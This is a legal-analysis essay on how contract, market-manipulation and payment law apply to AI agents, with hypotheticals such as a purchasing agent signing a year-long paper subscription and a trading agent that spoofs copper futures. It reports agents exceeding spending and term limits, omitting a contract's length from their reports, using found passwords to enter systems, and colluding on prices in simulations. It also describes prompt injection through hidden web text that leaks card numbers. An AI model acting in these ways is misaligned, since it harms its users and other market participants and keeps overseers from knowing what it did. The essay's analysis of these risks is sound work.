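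The majority's rule lets traders know at once that their trades will stand, which matters a lot on an exchange where a buyer may resell within seconds. But Mance has the better argument on these facts, since hardly anyone who chooses automated trading is agreeing by that choice to pay 250 times the market price because of a forgotten password.

### When no programmer foresaw the deal

Boonen could explain to the majority why his program sold at 10 bitcoin. Nobody can explain System C's year-long subscription in the same way, because neither the developer, the deployer nor the user chose a year. The developer trained the model but had never heard of this supplier. The deployer allowed it to accept terms, and the user wrote one sentence about a quarter's supply of paper.

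The gap matters most when the AI agent's user gains from somebody else's mistake. Suppose a supplier drops a digit and lists paper at $0.55 a ream instead of $5.50, and System C buys 520 reams for $286. A human buyer would probably suspect an error, and System C's log might contain the words "possible pricing mistake". But the user was asleep, and neither the developer nor the deployer had considered such a case. If the knowledge must be in a programmer's mind, the studio keeps the paper at the mistaken price, because no programmer knew of the error.

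The Singapore judges wanted to avoid this kind of result. They quoted two commentators, Low and Mik, who warned that anyone trading by algorithm could become immune from the law of mistake, because no human knows about the deal when it happens. The court's solution was to look to the programmer, but this works only if the programmer decided something relevant. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop further for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

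Agency law usually treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent learned while doing the job, so an assistant who noticed the wrong price could not protect her employer by staying quiet. That rule would help here, but it doesn't fit the instrument view, because instruments have no knowledge to pass on. A court could still treat information that reached the studio's software as information the studio had received, much like an unopened letter in its office. This would be a new extension of the law, though it seems a reasonable one.

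Mance's test adapts more easily because it doesn't depend on who wrote a rule. Any reasonable buyer who saw paper at a tenth of its usual price would suspect a mistake. The test is less help to a principal who regrets a deal. System C's subscription works out at $5 a ream when the usual supplier was charging $6.50, so a reasonable trader would see nothing wrong with it. The same missing state of mind is a bigger problem for market offences, where a regulator may have to prove intent.

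### Who owes the $10,400?

#### If the supplier knew of no limit

Suppose System C accepted the subscription on the supplier's website, using the studio's account. The studio was using System C to buy paper and had given it the power to accept terms. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, the studio can't get out of the contract just because nobody reviewed it. Under article 7 of the Model Law, System C's acceptance counts as the studio's own act, even if nobody at the studio expected the result.

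The supplier saw an ordinary order from a real business at a normal price. It knew nothing about the 13 weeks or the $3,000, which appeared only in a message between the user and the software. Article 8 wouldn't help the studio either. A business that lets software accept suppliers' terms can reasonably expect it to accept a long contract eventually, and this supplier had no reason to think the studio expected otherwise.

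The contract therefore probably binds the studio for the full year, but the studio may not end up paying all $10,400. If it cancels after the first quarter, the supplier still has the undelivered paper and could resell it, so a court might award less than the remaining $7,800. The contract may also let the studio cancel. If the supplier has already charged the studio's card, a dispute about that payment follows separate rules.

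The answer changes if the supplier hid an instruction on its page for purchasing software to take the annual plan and not mention its length. The supplier would then struggle to argue that it thought the studio wanted a year. It would have known it was trying to hide the plan's length from the buyer, which should satisfy the second condition of article 8 and might also amount to fraud.

#### If the studio had published a limit

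Now suppose every order from System C carries a notice: "Our purchasing software cannot agree to more than 13 weeks or $3,000 in total. Anything larger needs the office manager's signature." The supplier's website accepts the annual plan anyway.

The studio still used System C to buy paper, but it had told the supplier which deals the software could make, so the supplier could no longer reasonably believe that the studio had agreed to a year-long subscription. If a court applied apparent authority to software by analogy, it would cover only deals within that limit. Article 8 would probably help the studio too, because a supplier that has received the notice should know that the studio doesn't expect its software to exceed the limit. The subscription therefore probably doesn't bind the studio, although the studio would have to pay for any paper it kept and used.

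Article 8 covers what a party could reasonably be expected to know, as well as what it actually knew. The supplier would therefore have a weak argument if it said that nobody there read the notice because its checkout is also software. If only actual knowledge counted, any company could avoid knowing about a customer's limits by automating its sales desk.

But the studio has to get the notice to the supplier, and posting it on a website may not be enough. In *Quoine*, the exchange had posted a warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the warning wasn't part of the contract because the exchange hadn't given users sufficient notice of it. That dispute concerned a contract term rather than a limit on authority, but a studio that mentions its limit only on an obscure web page runs a similar risk. It is safest to state the limit in the order itself,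 in a form the supplier's software can check, perhaps as part of a delegation record.

The studio must also stick to its limit. If it had paid for three earlier annual contracts that System C signed despite the notice, a supplier who knew this could reasonably conclude that the studio no longer meant the limit to apply.

### Engineering limits, developers' duties and disclosures

Desai and Riedl would rather prevent such disputes than find better ways to settle them. They argue that modern software can restrain AI agents in ways "arguably stronger" than the law's restraints on human agents. Much of this restraint comes from application programming interfaces (APIs), through which AI agents use other companies' software. The threat of a lawsuit may make a human assistant careful, but a signing tool that rejects every contract longer than 13 weeks would prevent an AI agent from agreeing to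 the subscription at all.

They are right about limits that software can check, such as length, price and supplier. But the company running an API sets its limits in its own interest. The paper supplier's API will accept an annual plan because the supplier wants to sell one. The studio needs its own limits, and these can't cover everything it would object to.

Desai and Riedl also want AI agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. This would help only if the explanation were complete. System C's final report left out the length of the contract, and its plan might have left it out too. Ordinary software could instead copy the length and total price from the supplier's terms and show them to the user.

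#### Developers as "shadow principals"

Law professor Christina Lee is more concerned about who influences the software. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, she argues that developers who design and market AI agents are "shadow principals". They have a lasting but hidden influence over what an AI agent does for its user, yet they fit none of agency law's existing categories. Courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them to protect users and outsiders. Lee proposes reshaping existing duties, such as loyalty, to take account of these developers.

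An example from Riedl and Desai shows why this might be necessary. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human legal agent who did this would have broken her duty of loyalty. The user has lost $25 and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

The purchase would normally still bind the user, since she asked for the item at under $500 and got it. Any remedy would therefore have to come from the company behind the AI agent. Riedl and Desai want developers to train models to be loyal to users and to tell sellers whom they are buying for. Such training would be useful, but a developer that earns money from disloyal recommendations has a reason not to do it well. Lee's proposal would address that conflict more directly by making loyalty a legal duty.

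It is hard to decide how far the duty should go. Training affects nearly everything a model does, so a duty covering all of a developer's influence could make the developer answerable for every bad purchase. A ban on secretly profiting from users' purchases would be narrower and easier to enforce, because the developer's agreements with sellers would be evidence of a breach. But it would not help the studio if System C chose the subscription only because it misread "for the quarter".

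#### Disclosures that no human reads

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argues that EU consumer law has to adapt because its disclosure rules assume a human reader. According to The Regulatory Review, he also warns about prompt injection.

The studio is a business, so most consumer rules wouldn't protect it. But suppose a freelance illustrator buys paper for her hobby through the same software. The supplier's checkout displays "12 months, $10,400 in total" and requires confirmation. System C processes the words and confirms. The supplier has disclosed the contract's length and total price, but the illustrator hasn't learned either from the disclosure.

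The American statute has the same weakness. Its drafters recommended confirmation screens so that people could catch their errors, but an AI agent can click through a confirmation screen as easily as any other page.

The law could treat a consumer as having read whatever her AI agent processed. That would be simple for sellers, who often can't tell whether a customer is using software, but it would also let them satisfy a consumer-protection rule without informing any consumer. The law could instead require her to read every disclosure herself, but that would remove much of the benefit of using an AI agent, and she would probably start approving disclosures without reading them.

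Busch urges lawmakers to design consumer law for both humans and machines. The European Law Institute has made a start with model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner date to 2025. A workable rule might let software handle routine terms supplied in a format it can compare with the user's limits, but require that the buyer herself be told the length and total cost of any continuing commitment before it takes effect. The illustrator would then have to read only two figures, 12 months and $10,400.

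## Applying rules that require intent or knowledge

The design studio may owe its supplier $10,400 even though nobody there wanted a year's worth of paper, because contracts depend mainly on outward conduct. Rules that punish people more often depend on what somebody meant or knew. A shop assistant who tells a customer that a returned printer is new commits fraud if they know about the return, but not if they misread the label. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act likewise covers a person who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorisation, so someone who follows a link and accidentally enters a private system doesn't break it.

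Rules that require intent or knowledge use a person's state of mind to separate wrongdoing from innocent acts that look the same. They also leave people some room for error. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) give the example of American defamation law. A public figure who sues has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Otherwise people might avoid criticising politicians for fear of getting a detail wrong.

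The law grades states of mind. Suppose a trader posts online that a copper mine has flooded, when it hasn't:

- Intent means acting in order to bring about a result. He posts the story so that the price of copper will rise. Some rules also count a result as intended if the person knows it is practically certain to follow.
- Knowledge means awareness of a fact. He knows the mine is dry.
- Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. He suspects that the story is false and posts it without checking.
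- Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and requires no awareness of the risk. He believes the story, but a careful person would have checked it.

Scienter is the mental element in securities fraud. American courts define it as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most also accept extreme recklessness, but negligence isn't enough.

### Spoofing by fixed algorithm: *United States v. Coscia*

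The Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing on US futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell goods at a later date. The Act defines spoofing as placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone trades against it (7 U.S.C. § 6c(a)(5)).

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit on a criminal conviction, explains how spoofing makes money. In its example, corn costs $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. He offers to sell huge amounts at $3.04, then at $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a large supply of corn and lower their own prices. He buys at $3.00, then cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them.

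Michael Coscia did this for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned. In one round, he offered five copper contracts at slightly above the market price, and his software placed large buy orders just below his offer. The apparent demand lifted the price, and the five contracts sold. He then bid for five contracts at a lower price while the software offered to sell 184. The price fell, he bought, and the software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two thirds of a second. Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders this way and made $1.4 million.

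Cancelling orders is not an offence in itself. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The court replied that a legitimate trader cancels an order because of something that happens after placing it, while a spoofer never intends the order to be filled. The prosecution therefore had to prove what Coscia intended when he placed the orders.

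Coscia's instructions to the programmer, Jeremiah Park, were among the best evidence. Park testified that Coscia wanted a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. An order fills when somebody trades against it. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when part of a large order had filled, or when the small order had filled completely. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The jury convicted him, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

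Coscia's software followed fixed rules, so the jury could treat his intent when he commissioned it as his intent each time it placed an order. The judges in *Quoine* relied on the same connection when they asked what the programmer knew.

### When an AI agent finds the same pattern

Suppose a small trading firm gives an AI agent an account for copper futures and tells it, "Trade profitably, and keep losses under $50,000." In its third week, the agent starts placing large orders opposite its small ones and cancelling the large ones within a second. Other traders lose money as they did to Coscia, but nobody at the firm asked the agent to place decoy orders.

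The AI agent may come closest to having the intent to cancel. Its log might contain the plan "cancel the large bids once the sale fills". But the spoofing ban applies to "any person", and the AI agent isn't one. The firm and the employee who wrote the instruction wanted a profit, which is different from wanting to cancel orders. The developer had never heard of the account. If a court treats the AI agent as the firm's instrument, the orders are the firm's own acts, but the firm still lacks the intent that would make them spoofing.

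This changes once somebody finds out what the AI agent is doing. If a manager reads the log on Friday and lets the agent keep trading on Monday, she knows it will place large orders and cancel them. A prosecutor could then argue that she intends this as much as Coscia did.

The statute also covers conduct "of the character of" spoofing. After *Coscia*, a regulator would seem to have only a weak argument that this includes the pattern of orders without any intent. The court treated the words about intent to cancel as the definition of spoofing, and relied on them in rejecting Coscia's claim that the law was too vague.

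The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, can also use two broader rules of its own:

| Rule | State of mind required | Does the copper firm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), spoofing | Intent, when placing an order, to cancel it before execution | Probably not, until somebody there learns of the pattern and lets it continue |
| CFTC Rule 180.1, manipulative or deceptive schemes | Intent or recklessness | Yes, if somebody there consciously ignored a serious risk of such trading |
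| CFTC Rule 180.2, price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Probably not, because recklessness isn't enough |

In a nonbinding letter of December 2024, CFTC staff (2024) reminded firms that their existing duties apply whether they build an AI system or buy one, and that they should assess its risks. The staff suggested that exchanges could use AI to detect abuses such as wash trading, in which traders fake activity by dealing with themselves. They did not mention spoofing or address whose intent counts when no person chose the orders.

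Lawyers at Husch Blackwell write on LexBlog that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading. They think it is unclear how those precedents apply to a system that places and withdraws orders on its own logic. A regulator may still be able to penalise the copper firm for poor trading controls without proving manipulation.

The law on unauthorised access has the same gap. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a competitor's price list, and the agent finds a password in a public file and uses it to log in. The user intended to get the prices but may never have considered how the agent would do so. AI agents have also entered other companies' systems without such a request, as Google's Gemini model did during a test.

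### Three kinds of AI manipulation

Many cases involving AI are easier than the copper firm's. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Alessio Azzutti sorts market manipulation into AI-assisted, AI-enabled and AI-dependent forms. In the first two, a human wrongdoer uses AI as a tool. In the AI-dependent form, human intent may be unclear because the system is so hard to interpret.

One way to separate assisted from enabled manipulation is to ask whether the person could have carried out the scheme without the software. If a trader has a chatbot polish his false story about the mine, the manipulation is AI-assisted, since he could have written the story himself. If he has an AI agent run 5,000 fake accounts to spread the story and trade on the reaction minute by minute, the manipulation is AI-enabled, since the scheme would be impractical without AI. Coscia's scheme resembles the second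 case, because no human could have placed and cancelled his orders by hand in two thirds of a second.

In both cases, investigators can use the trader's prompts as evidence of intent, as prosecutors used Park's testimony against Coscia. A prompt such as "Make it look as though everyone wants copper" is enough to reveal his intent, even if it doesn't specify the steps.

The copper firm's case is AI-dependent if its instruction was sincere. But a cynical trader could write the same words hoping that the AI agent would spoof for him. American criminal law addresses part of this problem by treating a person as knowing something if he believes it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. An investigator should therefore find out what the trader had read about such systems and whether he had switched off the log.

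An AI agent can also be the victim of manipulation, which *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) treats as a separate category. If somebody plants the story about the mine for trading software to read, the software's purchases may push up the price, but the intent belongs to whoever planted the story.

### What trading and pricing experiments have found

AI-dependent manipulation occurs in simulated markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI trader trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), whose only task was to maximise profit. The trader discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders, which are orders to trade at a stated price or better.

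Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave a similar trader 21 steps in which to buy and sell. It had to start and finish with no holdings, so on average it could profit only by moving the price itself. In their market, one large trade moves the price less than the same quantity traded in small pieces. Twenty purchases of one unit each push the price up by 20 increments, while a single sale of 20 units pushes it down by only about 1.35 increments. A trader can therefore profit by buying gradually to raise the price and then selling in bulk. The software was not given information about how prices responded to trades, but it found profitable versions of this strategy when prices were moderately volatile. It did not find them when random price movements were large.

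The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) covers another experiment, in which a trader trained by reinforcement learning controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead a second trader that bought and sold based on the mood of the posts, and the first trader's profit rose by about 50%.

Language models with ordinary trading tasks have behaved better. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,680 simulated sessions with two Claude models, and the only alerts were for trades the models made with themselves. The difference may come from training, since a trader that learns by trial and error is rewarded for each profitable manipulation, while a language model given a one-off task has no such history in that market. So the evidence of risk is stronger for a firm that trains its own software on trading profits than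 for one that connects a general-purpose model to an account.

#### High prices without an agreement

Language models more easily find ways to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without anyone designing them to collude.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with inexpensive models from four companies. Each market had four sellers, each a model that had to maximise its long-run profit. The models couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. They saw the last 20 rounds of prices, their own sales and profits, and brief notes they had written to themselves. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds.

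A unit cost 1.00 to make. Sellers that competed fully would charge 1.33 and earn about 0.08 a round each, while sellers acting together as a monopoly would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. Lee measured how much of the gap between these two profits the models captured:

| All four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

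So the Claude sellers earned about 0.18 each per round, more than twice the competitive profit. The GPT sellers weren't competing either. Their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise prices the most but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly. A regulator that went after the seller that raised the price could miss the sellers that profited most.

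None of this is necessarily illegal. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and a seller may usually match a rival's high price on its own. This requirement causes the same difficulty as the intent requirement does in spoofing, because the harm can occur without an agreement.

The results also depend on how the seller sets up its software. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that models sustained high prices when they set one price each round after seeing the full history, including rivals' prices. The models moved towards competitive prices when they saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically chose a range of prices with a probability for each.

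All these markets were simulated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded AI agents coordinating across firms in a live market, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Inferring recklessness from deployment

A regulator could use these experiments to argue that the copper firm was reckless. Researchers have shown that software trained to seek profit can learn to spoof if it can cancel orders. A firm that trains its AI agent to seek profit and lets it cancel orders, with nothing to block spoofing, has arguably ignored a serious risk. This argument needs no new law, since Rule 180.1 already covers recklessness.

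But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the published results are mixed. If using a profit-seeking AI agent were reckless in itself, a firm whose software had never broken a rule would be as reckless as the copper firm. A court might also be tempted to assume that the firm must have foreseen the problem because it happened.

How the firm deployed the AI agent and what it learned beforehand can be evidence of its intent or knowledge. Bichler and colleagues' results support this approach, because a seller could choose and test the settings that affected prices. Suppose the copper firm had simulated 200 trading days and found decoy orders on six, or 3%. If real days were similar, the chance of decoy orders on at least one day in a month of 20 trading days would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A firm that saw those results and deployed the agent without a safeguard would be hard to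 defend.

Showing that an agent's instructions included "do not manipulate the market" wouldn't help a firm much. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a written ban on collusion in simulated two-firm markets. Lee reports that the ban alone did not reduce collusion, whereas an outside enforcement mechanism did. A firm that relies only on such an instruction should know that it may fail.

A recklessness standard works well against a firm that saw warnings but poorly against one that never tested anything, because that firm can say it knew of no risk. Recklessness can't support a spoofing charge against either firm.

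### Judging the conduct by an objective standard

Because AI programs may not have states of mind, Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people who design, maintain and use the programs would have to take reasonable care, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective tests exist to protect human freedom, which software does not have. They also argue that no one should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent.

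Others would ascribe intent more selectively. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction called "Operational Agency", which courts would apply after the event. Neither proposal would make the software a legal person.

Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable firm would have foreseen and prevented the decoy orders. The copper firm could no longer defend itself by saying it never ran a test. Two US senators proposed a similar approach in a December 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have removed the scienter requirement for securities violations involving AI and made firms strictly liable unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the violations.

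Punishing spoofing without proof of intent could frighten people away from legitimate business, because people bear the penalty, not the software. High-frequency traders cancel nearly all their orders, so intent is the main thing that separates a spoofer from an honest trader who changes his mind quickly. Without an intent requirement, a cautious firm might stop offering to buy and sell in fast markets, which would make trading harder for everyone. Courts also can't drop the requirement, because it is written into the spoofing statute.

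Legislators could meet most of this objection by limiting the objective standard to civil penalties and defining which steps count as reasonable. A firm that blocked large, short-lived orders opposite its own small ones would then know it had met the standard. Only people who meant to manipulate the market could be sent to prison. Ayres and Balkin themselves still count human intent where it exists. In their view, someone who writes a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure would still be acting with malice.

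Azzutti's proposal to define market manipulation by the harm it does would also reduce the need to find intent. An objective civil standard seems to suit AI-dependent manipulation best, because it depends on precautions that a firm can take and a regulator can check. But applying it to spoofing would need new legislation.

### Placing legal duties on the AI agent

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly and require their makers to design them to refuse illegal acts. An AI agent would become a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. They compare the agent to a knife used in a stabbing. We blame the person holding the knife, but if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

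At present such a duty would have no legal basis. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI systems to follow the law to telling cows to follow it, because no law applies to either. One could ask instead whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this test will become harder to apply as AI agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

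An AI agent would still need something that counts as intent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to pursue a result, which software can have whether or not it has feelings. They suggest several kinds of evidence:

- Information in the AI agent's input could count as something it knew.
- Instructions from its developer and user could help to show what it intended.
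- Its written reasoning could serve as a partial explanation of what it was doing.
- Research into the internal workings of models might eventually show whether it foresaw a result.

If all this failed, legislators could write offences with no mental element for AI agents. An AI agent would commit false advertising, for example, if it made a false statement in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

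Critics doubt that such duties would achieve much. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) questions whether developers can build lasting legal compliance into a model. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan objects to the related idea of legal personhood for AI. She writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and prosecute. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Duties that no one can be punished for breaking could also encourage companies to blame their software, as Air Canada did.

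O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and principals would have their own obligation to make sure their AI agents follow the law. The AI agent's duty would be the standard for judging those developers and principals, and it could also make vicarious liability possible. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected such liability because an AI system can't commit a wrong, but O'Keefe points out that software with legal duties could commit one by breaching them.

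This would be most useful as a design requirement, before any harm occurs. The copper firm's AI agent would have to recognise the decoy orders as spoofing and refuse to place them. If it placed them anyway, the firm or the developer would still have to pay the fine, and a court would need a rule for choosing between them.

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. If the log contains "cancel before anyone accepts", a court has good reason to infer a plan to spoof, but the absence of those words wouldn't prove there was no plan. Without them, the court could compare how often the large and small orders filled, as the jury did in *Coscia*.

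## Payments and securities trades: establishing who gave the order

A bank or broker has seconds to act on an order, so the rules on payments and securities trading settle in advance whose order it counts as. Under payment rules, that depends on whether a customer handed over her card details or approved the charge. Under trading rules, it depends on whether a firm tested the program before letting it trade.

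### A $480 flight on a $200 limit

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, "Book me a flight to Denver on Friday, and spend up to $200." The cheapest seat left costs $480, and the agent buys it with her card. The airline charged its ordinary fare and will fly her there. The $200 limit appears only in her message to the agent, so neither the airline nor her bank has seen it.

She wants the extra $280 back. Payment law generally treats the $480 as one payment and doesn't split it at her limit, so she has to challenge the whole charge, and she will probably lose the seat if she succeeds. Her chances depend on how she paid:

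| How she paid | Who bears the $280 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | The user | She "furnished" her card details, and the AI agent exceeded "the authority given" |
| US credit card | Probably the user | "Apparent authority" |
| EU card, and she approved $480 on her phone | The user | She gave "consent" to that amount |
| EU card, and she approved only $200 | Her bank, at least at first | She gave no consent to $480 |
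| EU card, and the AI agent used her password and codes | Unclear, but possibly the user | Whether she consented, or showed "gross negligence" |

#### US debit cards

Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. In the text reproduced by Lexaris, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. The user never authorised spending $480, which seems to help her. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave an "access device", such as a card or PIN.

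The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that interprets the regulation, explains this exclusion in its official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. Under it, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. On that reading, the user bears the whole $480, and calling the bank afterwards protects her only against later payments. She has also received a benefit, the flight.

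Lawyers disagree about whether the comment covers AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" against the user. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats it as an open question whether giving an AI agent access to an account counts as providing an access device.

Part of the difficulty is the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but that doesn't help the user much. If the company running the AI agent initiated the payment, that company is a person, and the user gave it her card details. If the AI agent was merely her instrument, she initiated the payment herself, and a payment is unauthorised only if somebody else initiated it. She loses either way, so Goodwin seems to have the better reading.

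The result could be different if a thief made the payment. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it got the access device from the consumer through fraud. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads the AI agent to send her card number to a thief, who then spends $480. She could argue that the thief obtained the number from her through fraud, even though the thief deceived only her software. If she won, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* would generally limit her loss to $50 if she reported the theft within two business days of learning of it, or $500 if she reported it later. She also has to report any unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, or she may be liable for later ones. If the hidden text only led the AI agent to buy a more expensive ticket, her argument would be much weaker.

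Different rules apply to business accounts. State law lets the design studio and its bank agree in advance on a security procedure for bank transfers, such as System C's payments to the paper supplier. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the studio even if nobody authorised it.

#### US credit cards

Under Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, the user's liability depends partly on whether whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority would depend on what the airline could see, which was valid card details and an order in the user's name, with no sign of a $200 limit. A court that applied the test to software would therefore probably require her to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association also considers this unclear. If the court found no authority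 and no benefit to her, she would owe at most $50.

A consumer who paid by credit card can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects people who merely dislike an AI agent's choice to frame their complaints this way, at the merchant's expense. This user would have a weak case, because the airline is offering the flight it sold.

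#### EU cards

EU payment law relies more on checks made at the moment of payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. For most online payments, the bank must also carry out strong customer authentication, which checks at least two of something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). She must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

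If a customer's banking app shows a $480 payment to an airline and she approves it with her fingerprint, she has consented, whatever she told the AI agent earlier. If she approved $200 and the bank let $480 through, her approval doesn't cover the payment. The bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, though it may be able to recover the money from the airline's side.

The case is hardest if she gave the AI agent her password and access to the codes on her phone. The bank's records would then show a successful authentication, although she never saw the amount. Under the directive, such records don't necessarily prove she authorised the payment. But she has a duty to keep her credentials safe, and she bears the loss if she breached that duty deliberately or through gross negligence. The bank could also argue that by sharing the codes she consented to whatever the AI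 agent bought.

If she authorised a company to collect a later payment without fixing the amount, EU law also lets her reclaim a charge that exceeds what she could reasonably have expected, as long as she asks within eight weeks. This right suits AI agents better than authentication does, because it depends on what she could reasonably have expected, even if she wasn't there when the payment went through. But it applies only to payments initiated by or through the payee.

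#### A claim against the company running the AI agent

Even if her bank owes her nothing, the user may have a claim against the company that runs the AI agent. Goodwin considers this dispute less settled because it depends on what the user said, how the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist. Her case is easy by those standards because the $200 limit was plain. Goodwin's harder example is a connecting flight that meets every preference the user stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user assumed she would be able to make the connection, so she never listed that as a requirement.

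The money may still be hard to recover, because hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $280. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association conference doubted that many people would pursue small claims against these companies, partly because online terms often require arbitration and restrict group lawsuits.

### Card-network rules and regulators' statements on purchases by AI agents

Card networks have begun to write their own rules. On 18 April 2026, Visa released a framework for purchases made by AI agents, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputed charges, describes the version of 24 October in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). The company running an AI agent must verify the cardholder's identity and get her consent before acting on payment instructions.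 It may use only criteria she has set, her instructions must have an expiry date, and confirmation of the order must remain available for at least 120 days.

The same rules, as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, make the cardholder responsible for what the company does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". In the flight example, the company would have broken Visa's rules by spending more than $200, but Visa would still treat the purchase as the user's. Visa could disqualify the company from its programme, but that wouldn't refund her. The breach would still be useful evidence in her claim against the company, and network rules can't take away her rights under Regulations E and Z.

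Mastercard requires clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable AI agent, but Chargeflow found nothing in Mastercard's published principles about who bears a loss. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, calls the division of liability among merchants, card issuers and AI platforms "largely unresolved". This is truer of mistakes than of ordinary fraud, for which the card networks already have procedures. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts that private systems, including signed payment mandates, will determine how people dispute purchases made by AI agents long before courts or legislatures do.

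Some products avoid the problem by requiring the user's approval at checkout. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for some US subscribers, who approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. Chargeflow reports that OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance. These features will be more convenient, but they will again raise the question of what the user agreed to.

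A spending limit has to match the instruction. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* lets customers either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit. A $1,000 monthly limit would have allowed the $480 flight, but a $200 cap on each charge would have stopped it.

#### Proposals from governments

As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March to make sure consumers who use an approved AI agent keep their right to have errors corrected. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was too early for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using AI agents to avoid blame.

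The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would make companies that offer shopping AI agents let consumers choose among three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or confirm none. A company with a conflict of interest, such as a payment from the seller, would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation under any setting. The proposal excludes financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law. The Act would make it easier to prove which setting a user chose, but a user who chose "confirm none" could still dispute what she had asked for.

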